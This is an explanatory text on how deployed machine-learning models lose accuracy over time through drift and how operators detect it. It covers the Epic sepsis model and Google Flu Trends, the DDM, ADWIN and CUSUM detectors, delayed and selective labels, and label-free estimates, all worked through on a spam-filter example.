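Outside medicine, few published studies follow models in business use. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) follows a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers will leave. The model met its targets for up to about five months. Precision then fell sharply while recall hardly changed, and the researchers checked the inputs but did not find an explanation. The study covers only three overlapping six-month periods, too few to show whether the drop reflected lasting drift or was temporary.

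### What went wrong with a sepsis model

People often cite the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of a medical model that failed in use. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC in this test was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

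A loss of 0.13 to 0.20 is far larger than those in the long follow-ups, and there is no evidence that the passage of time caused it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to recognise sepsis that doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. The gap existed on the first day of use, so it counts as mismatch at launch, and much of it came from the difference in how sepsis was defined.

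A model's measured performance can vary with the definition of sepsis, even within one hospital group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) ran a newer version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing doctors the results. On the same visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. They detected no drift over the study's five and a half months.

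The original model also did not clearly get worse after 2019. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the old version in the background at four health systems, including Michigan, at various times between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.63, because the definition of sepsis and most of the hospitals were different. But the AUC varied by 0.19 between hospitals, which is more than any decline over time that such figures could reveal.

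#### The alerts of April 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to a change in the patients that "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". That would be concept drift, since a fever had become more likely to mean COVID-19. The letter is a first-hand account, as one of its authors chaired the committee that made the decision, but it contains no measurements of the model's accuracy.

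In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and during the first wave. Alerts rose from 953 a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 1,363 a day three weeks after them. Over the same period, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%. The absence of healthier patients could explain a rise to at most 14% (953/6,634), so at least 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a different way.

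The inputs certainly changed in this case, so data drift is well established. Concept drift is plausible but unmeasured. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts also became less reliable. They mention that even correct alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is an older example, and its errors have at least as many possible causes. From 2008 to 2015 it used search queries to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Finlayson and colleagues note that it failed to capture the swine flu epidemic. The new virus spread in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, and the model had been trained on ordinary winters. In the winter of 2012–13 it erred in the other direction, estimating about twice the official figures.

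Concept drift is one explanation for the second error. Heavy news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms, so that the same queries no longer indicated as much illness. Another explanation is selection error, because Google had chosen the search terms from millions of candidates by how closely they matched a few years of past data, and some probably matched by luck. Google also kept changing its search page, and new suggestions there could have altered what people typed. The total error was very large, but the official flu figures don't show how much each cause contributed, so this case is weak evidence about the size of concept drift.

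### Failures get more attention

Published cases may overstate how often deployed models degrade, because a hospital whose model still works after five years has little reason to write a paper about it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 deployed models lose a noticeable amount of performance, and that researchers publish 10% of these cases but only 2% of the stable ones. The literature would then contain 20 models that degraded and 16 that stayed stable. A reader would conclude that more than half of all models degrade, when the true share is 20%.

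Those publication rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the choice of data can also skew results in the same direction. *LAMDA* presents its stronger drift as an advantage over other collections, which makes sense for studying drift but is misleading as a guide to how common drift is.

Other forms of selection hide losses. A model that an operator withdraws or replaces leaves no long record of decline. Michigan, for example, paused its sepsis alerts within weeks. Companies seldom publish the results of their credit and fraud models. Developers who evaluate their own models after deployment may also prefer to describe a loss as modest. The literature probably overstates how often models degrade, but it may omit some of the worst cases.

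### Typical size and speed

In the long follow-ups of clinical models with usable figures, AUC fell by between zero and about 0.01 a year. The children's emergency model was at the upper end, losing 0.053 in five years. In Hong Kong, the loss was about 0.003 a year. These losses are smaller than the differences Wong, Currey and colleagues found between hospitals using the same sepsis model.

Measures that depend on how common the outcome is, or on the probabilities being right, can change much more. By the end, the children's model's error in forecasting bed numbers was nearly four times as large, and the VA score's precision fell by more than a fifth while its AUC stayed stable. Drift therefore affects an operator who needs a reliable bed forecast more than one who only needs to know which patients to see first.

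A yearly average is a poor guide to when performance will fall. The VA score's precision hardly changed for two years and then fell by 2.7 points in a single year. The performance of malware detectors dropped sharply between two consecutive years, and the mobile operator's model missed its target after about five months. The malware and mobile results suggest that models of opponents and customers can lose performance faster than models of patients, but there are too few results, from too few datasets, to give a typical rate.

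## Detecting drift when correct answers are available

Researchers measured those losses from stored records, often years later, but an operator wants to notice a loss while the model is still in use. If correct answers keep arriving, the most direct way is to track how often the model is wrong. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call this dynamic drift testing, and it needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The correct answers can come from direct feedback, such as a user's rating of a recommended film, or from indirect feedback, such as which films the user went on to watch.

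The hardest part is choosing the threshold, which the syllabus does not explain. A filter with a true error rate of 7% may, by chance, make 4 mistakes in one batch of 100 messages and 11 in the next. A threshold just above 7% would cause frequent false alarms, while a much higher one would let real losses in accuracy continue for longer.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a rule that takes its threshold from the model's own record. Their Drift Detection Method (DDM) works as follows:

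1. Each time a correct answer arrives, update p, the share of errors among all n cases so far, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. Keep the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. These are p_min and s_min.
3. Give a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and start storing cases.
4. Raise the alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. Train a new model on the cases stored since the warning, and start counting again.

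If p + s falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and carries on.

Suppose the link filter has made 140 errors on its first 2,000 messages, and p + s is at its lowest at that point. Then p_min is 7% and s_min is √(0.07 × 0.93/2,000), or 0.57 points. The warning level is 8.1% and the alarm level is 8.7%. Spammers then move to plain text, and the error rate jumps to 31%. If errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after 48 messages and the alarm after 98. If the error rate rises only to 9%, the alarm comes after about 4,270 messages. The alarm may never come after a lasting rise to 8.5%, because p + s levels off below 8.7%.

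Gradual changes take longer to detect than sudden ones. If the error rate climbs steadily from 7% to 31% over 10,000 messages, the alarm comes after about 2,050 of them, when the filter is already wrong 12% of the time. A long stable record also slows DDM down, because p is an average over the whole record. After 20,000 messages at 7%, the jump to 31% would take about 300 messages to detect instead of 98.

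The alarm also does not guarantee a better model. In the sudden case, DDM would retrain the filter on only about 50 messages. Even with plenty of data, retraining on this mail would reproduce the old rule.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three learning algorithms on eight artificial datasets, in which the concept changed after every 1,000 examples. On one of them, a neural network's final error was 0.2% with DDM and 35.1% without it. The gains were much smaller for the perceptron, a simple linear model, which did slightly worse with DDM on three of the datasets. The researchers also tested DDM on electricity market records from New South Wales from 1996 to 1998. A decision tree retrained using DDM was wrong on 10.4% of the last day's price movements, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. Nobody knows when drift occurred in these records, so the result shows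 that DDM selected useful training data, but not that its alarms were correct. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one dataset.

### Comparing two parts of a window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the problem of the long record by discarding old results when they no longer match recent ones. It keeps a window of recent predictions, each marked right or wrong, and compares the error rate in an older part of the window with the rate in a newer part. As Khan and Sadaoui explain, it signals drift if the two rates differ by more than

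ε = √(ln(4W/δ)/(2m)),

where W is the number of results in the window and δ controls how readily the test raises an alarm. If the two parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, then 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. (Khan and Sadaoui call m the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but that would be twice as large and would make the threshold too low.) After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing and the comparison becomes more precise.

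With δ = 0.01, ADWIN detects the jump from 7% to 31% after about 126 messages if the window holds 2,000 earlier ones, and after about 139 if it holds 20,000, so a long stable period hardly delays detection. But it can miss small changes. With only 2,000 earlier messages, the threshold ε never falls below about 6.6 points, however many new messages arrive, so this version would not detect a rise from 7% to 9%. Common software versions can detect smaller changes because they use a tighter threshold based on the variance of the errors.

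### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from quality control in factories and is good at finding small, lasting changes. Let x_t be 1 if the model is wrong on case t and 0 if it is right. The operator sets an expected error rate μ₀, a small allowance k and an alarm threshold h, and calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k),

starting from zero. The alarm comes when S_t exceeds h.

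With μ₀ = 0.07 and k = 0.01, each mistake by the spam filter adds 0.92 to the sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.08. At an error rate of 7%, the sum tends to fall by 0.01 per message, so it stays close to zero. At 9% it tends to rise by 0.01 per message, and at 31% by 0.23. An excess of errors too small to notice in any one day's figures therefore accumulates until the sum crosses the threshold.

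The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative for operators who don't know the expected error rate in advance. It replaces μ₀ with x̄_i, the average error up to case i:

m_t = (x₁ − x̄₁ − k) + … + (x_t − x̄_t − k).

The test raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than h. If a fixed error rate replaces the running average, the test is the same as CUSUM. When performance declines slowly, the running average rises too, so m_t reflects only part of the decline.

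The approximate detection delays for the spam filter, in messages, are:

| Detector | Jump to 31% after 2,000 stable messages | Jump to 31% after 20,000 | Rise to 9% after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 100 | 300 | 4,300 |
| ADWIN, δ = 0.01 | 130 | 140 | No alarm expected |
| CUSUM, h = 20 | 90 | 90 | 1,700 |

This comparison shows what each detector does best, but it is not a fair ranking, because the three have different false-alarm rates and CUSUM starts with the correct value of μ₀. DDM suits large, sudden changes early in a model's use, ADWIN suits large changes that may come after a long stable period, and CUSUM suits small, lasting increases over a known error rate. Khan and Sadaoui recommend a variant of DDM for gradual change. It tracks the number of cases between consecutive errors, which for the spam filter is about 14 at first and 11 when its error rate is 9%. They also report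 that it is more sensitive to noise, and so more prone to false alarms.

### False alarms and detection delay

An operator can make any of these detectors faster by lowering its threshold, at the price of more false alarms. For CUSUM, the approximate averages are:

| Threshold h | Messages between false alarms | Delay after a rise to 9% | Delay after a jump to 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,500 | 700 | 45 |
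| 20 | 114,000 | 1,700 | 90 |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delays but makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. A provider that checks 1,000 messages a day would get a false alarm every five or six days with the lower threshold and about three a year with the higher one. The longer delay matters mainly for small changes. With the higher threshold, this provider would detect the rise to 9% a day later, but the jump to 31% only about an hour later. These figures assume that messages are independent. If the filter misclassifies 50 copies of one mailing in an afternoon, the sum can cross the threshold even though the long-run error rate has not changed.

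#### Testing every day

Many operators instead run an ordinary statistical test once a day. At the 5% level, such a test raises an alarm on 5% of days when nothing has changed, or about 18 days a year. The probability of at least one false alarm in a stable 30-day month is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the operator tests 14 independent measures every day, the probability of at least one false alarm on any given day is 51%. False alarms also accumulate with DDM, because the 95% and 99% confidence levels that Gama and colleagues give for its warning and alarm apply to a single check, and DDM checks after every case.

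The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the provider labels 500 messages a day, a single test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the day's error rate exceeds about 8.9%. Dividing the 5% among 30 daily tests raises this threshold to about 10.3%. If the true error rate then rises to 9%, the chance of an alarm on any given day is 15% instead of 54%, and the average wait for an alarm is about seven days instead of two.

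Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms from five drift tests over 30 simulated days without drift. The tests used only the inputs, but repeated testing also causes false alarms when error rates are monitored. Each day's batch was a random sample from one fixed collection of census records, and Singh repeated every simulation five times. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 12 days with batches of 150. With batches of 250 or more, false alarms almost disappeared. The index has a fixed threshold of 0.2, which is not adjusted for the larger chance variation in small batches.

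The other results are harder to interpret. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, raised an alarm on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30. Even a single test at the 5% level should raise one on about 1.5 days by chance. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results for all three tests that used it are identical with and without it. Perhaps the software had already applied the correction, or both versions used the same threshold. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the index in small batches, but not about the benefit of correcting for repeated tests.

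Statisticians have also developed tests that remain valid however often the operator looks. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reviews several of them. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 7%. The provider starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.31/0.07 for each error and by 0.69/0.93 for each correct answer. If the error rate really is 7%, the average factor is

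0.07 × (0.31/0.07) + 0.93 × (0.69/0.93) = 1,

so the bet is fair. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the provider checks it after every message for years. The disadvantage is that the stake shrinks towards zero during a long stable period, and after a change it has to recover before it can reach 20. CUSUM avoids this by not letting its sum fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

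### How the detectors compare in experiments

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods, nearly all of which monitor the model's performance. Five, including the variant of DDM, check its errors against control limits, and six, including ADWIN, compare windows of recent data. The other four use ensembles, which are groups of models, and reweight or replace the members as new data arrive. The researchers tested each method with two learning algorithms on eight data streams. Six were artificial, each with 40,000 cases and three known drifts, and two were real, one from an electricity market and one from network traffic.

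The ensembles did much better than the 11 other methods on the artificial streams. With a decision tree as the learner, the other methods had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.69 on streams with sudden drift, compared with 0.94 for the best ensemble, the adaptive random forest. On the real streams, the other methods had average AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best ensemble, which was a different one.

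Operators may still need drift detectors, since the adaptive random forest has one for each of its trees. The AUC reflects the combined performance of the learner, the detector and the retraining. On some artificial streams, it was close to 0.5 for all 11 methods, no better than chance, although the streams contained no noise. Poor retraining seems a more likely reason than late alarms. Khan and Sadaoui did not report false alarms or detection delays, although they knew when each artificial drift happened. They also did not test DDM itself, CUSUM or Page-Hinkley. Two detectors have identical scores on both real streams with both learners, which may be a copying error.

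### Correct answers that arrive late

All these methods need correct answers. A person can label an email in seconds, but a bank may need a year to learn whether a borrower will default. Suppose the bank grants 500 loans a month and counts only defaults that occur within 12 months. If borrowers' behaviour changes in January, the bank won't have complete outcomes for that month's loans until the following January, after granting about 6,000 more. The total delay is the wait for outcomes (the label delay) plus the time then needed to detect the change (the detection delay), and a better detector can shorten only the detection delay.

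Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, where banks wait for customers to report charges they don't recognise, and can last years in medicine. Regulated banks may need more time to check and approve a replacement model.

Some outcomes arrive early, but they are not a fair sample. A borrower can default in the third month, whereas the bank can count a loan as good only after the twelfth. An error rate based on the outcomes known so far would therefore give too much weight to defaults. The bank can correct for this by using the usual timing of defaults. If 40% of defaults normally occur in the first six months, and 24 of 1,000 new borrowers have defaulted by then, it can expect 24/0.4 = 60 in total. This method assumes that the timing has not drifted. If 60% of defaults now occur in the first six months, the true total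 will be only 40.

### Correct answers that never arrive

The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels because the model's decisions determine which correct answers become available.

Suppose the bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 5% of those approved default. Of the 300 it refuses, 60% would have defaulted. The model is wrong about the 35 approved applicants who default and the 120 refused applicants who would have repaid, 155 in all. Later, the economy improves for people like those the bank refuses, and only 20% of them would default. The model is now wrong about 35 + 240 = 275 applicants. But the default rate among the bank's borrowers is still 5%, so no detector that uses its records will raise an alarm.

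To find out, the bank could approve a random one in 20 of the applicants it would normally refuse. Over 10,000 applications, it would make 150 extra loans. About 90 of these borrowers would default before the change and about 30 after it, a difference too large to miss. The bank would have to absorb the losses from those 90 bad loans. A hospital could not withhold treatment from high-risk patients just to check its model's predictions.

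### Feedback from users

Gama and colleagues note that in some applications users give only partial feedback. It may also be biased. Suppose email users report 30% of the spam that the filter lets through, but only 5% of the legitimate messages that it wrongly flags, because few people look in the spam folder. For every 1,000 messages, the provider would receive:

| | Actual errors | Reported errors |
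|---|---|---|
| At the time of the test | 70 | 11 |
| Spam moves to plain text | 310 | 53 |
| Newsletters replace spam | 210 | 18 |
| Same mail as in the test, with a better "report spam" button | 70 | 20 |

The provider would notice the move to plain text, because reports rise almost fivefold. When newsletters replace spam, the number of errors triples but reports rise by much less, because the extra errors are in the spam folder. The new button, in the last row, doubles the number of reports about missed spam, a larger rise than the newsletters cause, even though the filter works as well as before. A detector applied to these reports would therefore raise an alarm for the button sooner than for the newsletters.

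A random sample of messages, labelled by people who see both the inbox and the spam folder, does not have this bias. The provider can use user reports as a quick signal between samples, as long as it records changes to the reporting system.

### Substitutes during the blind period

Solozobov proposes a score for how far an operator can still rely on its evidence about a model before outcomes arrive. The score is a weighted average of four quantities: the share of decisions with known outcomes, how recent those outcomes are, how well the model performs, and how closely current data resemble the reference data. If the share of known outcomes or the model's performance is too low, a further factor reduces the whole score. While performance is unknown, the operator estimates it from substitutes for the correct answers. Solozobov lists seven kinds, including customer complaints, disagreement between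 models, and early outcomes.

The paper tests three of them, which use only the inputs, the model's scores and its confidence. The data are 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered the data from the next five 30-day periods in three ways. Adding noise to some inputs noticeably lowered the estimated score in all five periods, as did changing both inputs and labels. When Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the fraud as legitimate without changing the inputs, the estimate did not change in any period. By the end, the score calculated from the actual labels had fallen to 0.008, while the estimate was still 0.294, the same as without drift.

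The last result was inevitable, because the substitutes used no labels and nothing else had changed. The ten successes are also less impressive than they seem, because they relied on a comparison that a real operator could not make. Solozobov counted a detection when the estimate fell more than 0.05 below the estimate for the same period without the artificial change. Solozobov also calculates that the score drops below its minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days even without drift, but this follows largely from the chosen rate of discounting older outcomes.

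Solozobov concludes that operators need to check real outcomes at regular intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate. This is feasible for card fraud, where an investigator can call the customer the next day, but not for loans, where nobody can find out today whether a new borrower will default next year.

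## Detecting drift without correct answers

A bank has new borrowers' applications and the model's predictions before it learns who will default. It can compare both with reference data, a fixed set of earlier cases such as the test set. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues call this static drift testing and treat a significant difference in either the inputs or the predictions as a sign of drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that operators use such differences to estimate performance because correct answers are often missing. How well the differences indicate performance depends on what has changed.

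### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the example in the syllabus, suits inputs that are numbers, such as the length of a message. Let F(v) be the share of messages with a length of v or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples at any length:

D = max |F_reference(v) − F_current(v)|.

With n reference messages and m current ones, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

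1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

The threshold is 19 percentage points with 100 old and 100 new messages, but only 1.9 points with 10,000 of each. With the larger samples, the test raises an alarm if 50% of the old messages and 52% of the new ones have at most 100 words. Few filters would become noticeably worse because of such a small change. The more data an operator has, the smaller the changes that count as significant, whether or not they affect performance.

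Operators can use the chi-squared test for categories, such as whether a message contains a link. Suppose 800 of 2,000 test messages have a link, and so do 230 of today's 500. Links appear in 41.2% of the combined sample, so the expected counts for an unchanged mix are 824 and 206. The test squares the difference between each actual count and its expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results for messages with and without links. The total is 5.9, above the 3.8 threshold for significance at the 5% level. But if links are still as strong a sign of spam as before, the link filter's accuracy has fallen only from 93% to 92.7%.

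The population stability index measures the size of a change instead of its significance. The operator sorts the values into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference cases, r, with its share of the current cases, c:

PSI = sum over all bins of (c − r) × ln(c/r).

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is a moderate warning, and anything higher is a large change. Some operators use 0.25 instead of 0.2 as the upper limit. Because these limits do not depend on the number of cases, a trivial change raises no alarm even across a million messages.

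Small batches can cause false alarms. With B bins, m current cases and a much larger reference set, the index averages about (B − 1)/m even when nothing has changed. Singh used ten bins, so the average for each input is about 9/50 = 0.18 with 50 records, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and 0.036 with 250 records. This helps explain why the index raised so many false alarms in Singh's small batches and hardly any in larger ones.

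### Comparing many inputs together

Testing inputs separately can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all messages used to have both a link and an attachment, and the other half had neither. Now half have only a link, and the other half have only an attachment. Links and attachments each still appear in 50% of messages, so no test of a single input will detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole cases, such as messages, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two cases are. If the reference and current samples come from the same distribution, a reference message should on average be as similar to a current message as to another reference message. The test calculates how far the average similarity within the samples exceeds the average similarity between them. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, it repeatedly shuffles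 the messages between the two samples and recalculates.

In the classifier test, the operator trains a second model on half of each sample to tell reference cases from current ones, then tests it on the rest. If the samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, the model should be right about half the time, so significantly better accuracy is evidence of drift. In the example with links and attachments, it could assign every message to the correct sample.

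A more general test can detect less drift than a narrower one. Singh also shifted the ages in the census records by 5 to 20 years. At best, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and the classifier test on 46%, while maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing with its default kernel. Only one of the 14 inputs had changed, which favours a test that examines each input separately, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does.

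### Two changes to the spam filter's mail

The link filter shows how little the size of a change in the inputs may reveal about the damage. When links spread from 40% to 60% of messages, the index is

(0.6 − 0.4) × ln(0.6/0.4) + (0.4 − 0.6) × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.16.

When spam moves to plain text, P(y|x) changes but the share of messages with links does not.

| | Links spread | Spam moves to plain text |
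|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link, and so flagged | 40% → 60% | 40% → 40% |
| Population stability index | 0.16 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy at telling new mail from old | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy lost by the filter | 1 point | 24 points |

The spread of links triggers a moderate warning, although it is close to being a harmless shift, a real change in the data that does not reduce performance. The move to plain text ruins the filter without triggering any warning. A higher threshold would prevent the unnecessary warning, but no threshold could detect the move to plain text, because the index is zero, as it would be if the mail had not changed.

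### The limit on detection without labels

Like the index, any other test that uses only inputs and predictions, however sophisticated, cannot detect concept drift that leaves P(x) unchanged. If an unchanged model always treats the same input in the same way, its predictions keep the same distribution as long as P(x) stays the same. The test therefore receives data with the same distribution before and after the drift, and it raises alarms afterwards at the same rate as it raised false alarms before.

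If P(x) changes too, a detector may raise an alarm, but the inputs still do not determine how much accuracy the model has lost. A rise in links from 40% to 60% could have any of these explanations:

| What happened | Spam in all mail | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Links spread, and are as strong a sign of spam as before | 56% | 92% |
| Spam increases, and both spam and legitimate mail contain links as often as before | 62% | 93% |
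| Legitimate senders add links to messages that had none | 39% | 73% |

The filter flags 60% of the mail in all three cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even an operator who knows the old joint distribution and the new mix of inputs perfectly can't determine a model's new accuracy, if the model could be any classifier, unless a further assumption also determines the new P(y|x). Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. No single method can therefore be right under both data drift and label shift when the operator doesn't know which has occurred. The type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, as *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

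### How many cases the tests need

When a change does affect the inputs, researchers can measure how quickly different tests detect it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early systematic comparison for images in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated ten kinds of change to sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, including noise, rotation and the removal of some or all examples of one class. Testing thousands of pixels directly is difficult, so they also tried several ways of summarising each image first.

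The best summary was the output of the image classifier itself, the probability that it assigned to each of the ten possible labels. The researchers ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten tests. These are the shares of simulated changes that three of the methods detected:

| Current images | Classifier's probabilities | Raw pixels | Classifier test |
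|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Average detection rates hide how much harder small changes are to detect than large ones. Using the classifier's probabilities, the researchers detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small changes. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect.

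A model's own outputs work well for detecting drift, which is convenient because operators already have them. But these outputs only summarise the inputs, and a summary can discard whatever changed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it unlikely when nobody is trying to deceive the test, but operators of spam filters and fraud models cannot assume that nobody is. None of the ten simulated changes gave the same images new correct labels, so the study did not test whether these methods detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

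#### Harmless shifts

Two of their other examples involve harmless shifts. In one, the reference images show objects photographed from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the current images show the same objects from the other side. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The other uses the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose training and test images are supposed to be a random split, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference), yet the shift did no noticeable harm.

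Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by having a person label the cases that the classifier test most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this required labelling only between one in a hundred and one in a thousand cases. The method works when the model's mistakes are among the cases that look new. After the move to plain text, no message looks newer than any other, so the method would have no basis for choosing which ones to label.

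### Estimating performance instead of shift

Other methods estimate the model's current accuracy directly rather than testing whether the inputs have changed. Each needs an assumption to replace the missing correct answers.

Importance weighting estimates current accuracy by giving more weight to labelled reference cases of a kind that has become more common. It assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same. If the share of messages with links rises from 40% to 60%, each old message with a link counts 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times and each one without a link counts 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times. With 90% accuracy on messages with links and 95% on those without, the weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.95 = 92%, which is the correct figure for the new mix. The method cannot estimate accuracy on kinds of input that the reference data do not contain.

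Black-box shift estimation assumes label shift, so that P(x|y) has stayed the same. In the test, the link filter flagged about 92% of spam and 7% of legitimate mail. If it now flags 60% of all mail, the new share of spam, s, has to satisfy

0.92s + 0.07(1 − s) = 0.60,

which gives s = 62%. From this the provider can calculate the accuracy. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the same assumption as the absence of concept drift, because it applies the term to P(x|y) instead of P(y|x).

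Confidence-based estimation estimates a model's accuracy by averaging the probabilities it assigns to its own answers. The link filter is 90% confident about messages with a link and 95% confident about the rest, so its average confidence was 93% during the test and fell to 92% after links became more common. The estimate is right if the model is still calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Garg and colleagues point out that neural networks calibrated on old data are rarely calibrated on new, different kinds of data.

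Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence for estimating accuracy without correct answers. Suppose a spam filter was right on 93% of its test messages. The provider finds the confidence level that the filter exceeded on 93% of those messages, say 0.70. If the filter exceeds 0.70 on only 88% of this month's messages, its estimated accuracy is 88%. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the old threshold may not be right for new data, and Garg and colleagues say that their method must fail for some shifts. For example, it would fail if the filter were confidently wrong about a new kind of spam.

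The link filter has only two confidence levels, too few for a threshold of this kind, but the other estimates are easy to compare with its true accuracy:

| | Importance weighting or average confidence | Black-box shift estimation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links spread | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Spam moves to plain text | 93% | 93% | 69% |
| Newsletters replace spam | 93% | 93% | 79% |
| Links become rarer and less suspicious | 94% | 93% | 92% |

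In the last row, importance weighting shows an improvement while the filter is getting worse, because it corrects for the smaller number of difficult messages but not for the weaker connection between links and spam.

More recent work aims to make the estimates depend less on the model's own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with POT, a method that also uses the proportions of the different correct answers in the training data. As the proportions in the detectors' predictions moved away from that reference, POT's estimates lost less accuracy than those from average confidence, and most were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. This may be accurate enough to notice a breakdown, but not to check whether a model still meets a requirement of 90%. Using the training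 proportions as the reference also seems risky if the proportions of correct answers have really changed, as in an epidemic.

#### When the assumption is wrong

An estimate based on a wrong assumption can be worse than no estimate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues show this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They simulated two changes. In one, more users were inactive. In the other, a fault in combining two database tables recorded zero activity for a random half of the users, whose real behaviour had not changed.

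They compared importance weighting with optimal transport. This method pairs current cases with labelled reference cases so that the inputs have to move as little as possible overall, and then copies the labels. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The baseline simply assumes that the model's F1 score is the same as before. The average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

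| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting fails after the database fault because it treats active users whose activity was recorded as zero like truly inactive users, who are more likely to cancel. The fault changes P(y|x) for the recorded inputs, although customers behave as before. Optimal transport fails when users actually become less active, because it treats them as if they were still active. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

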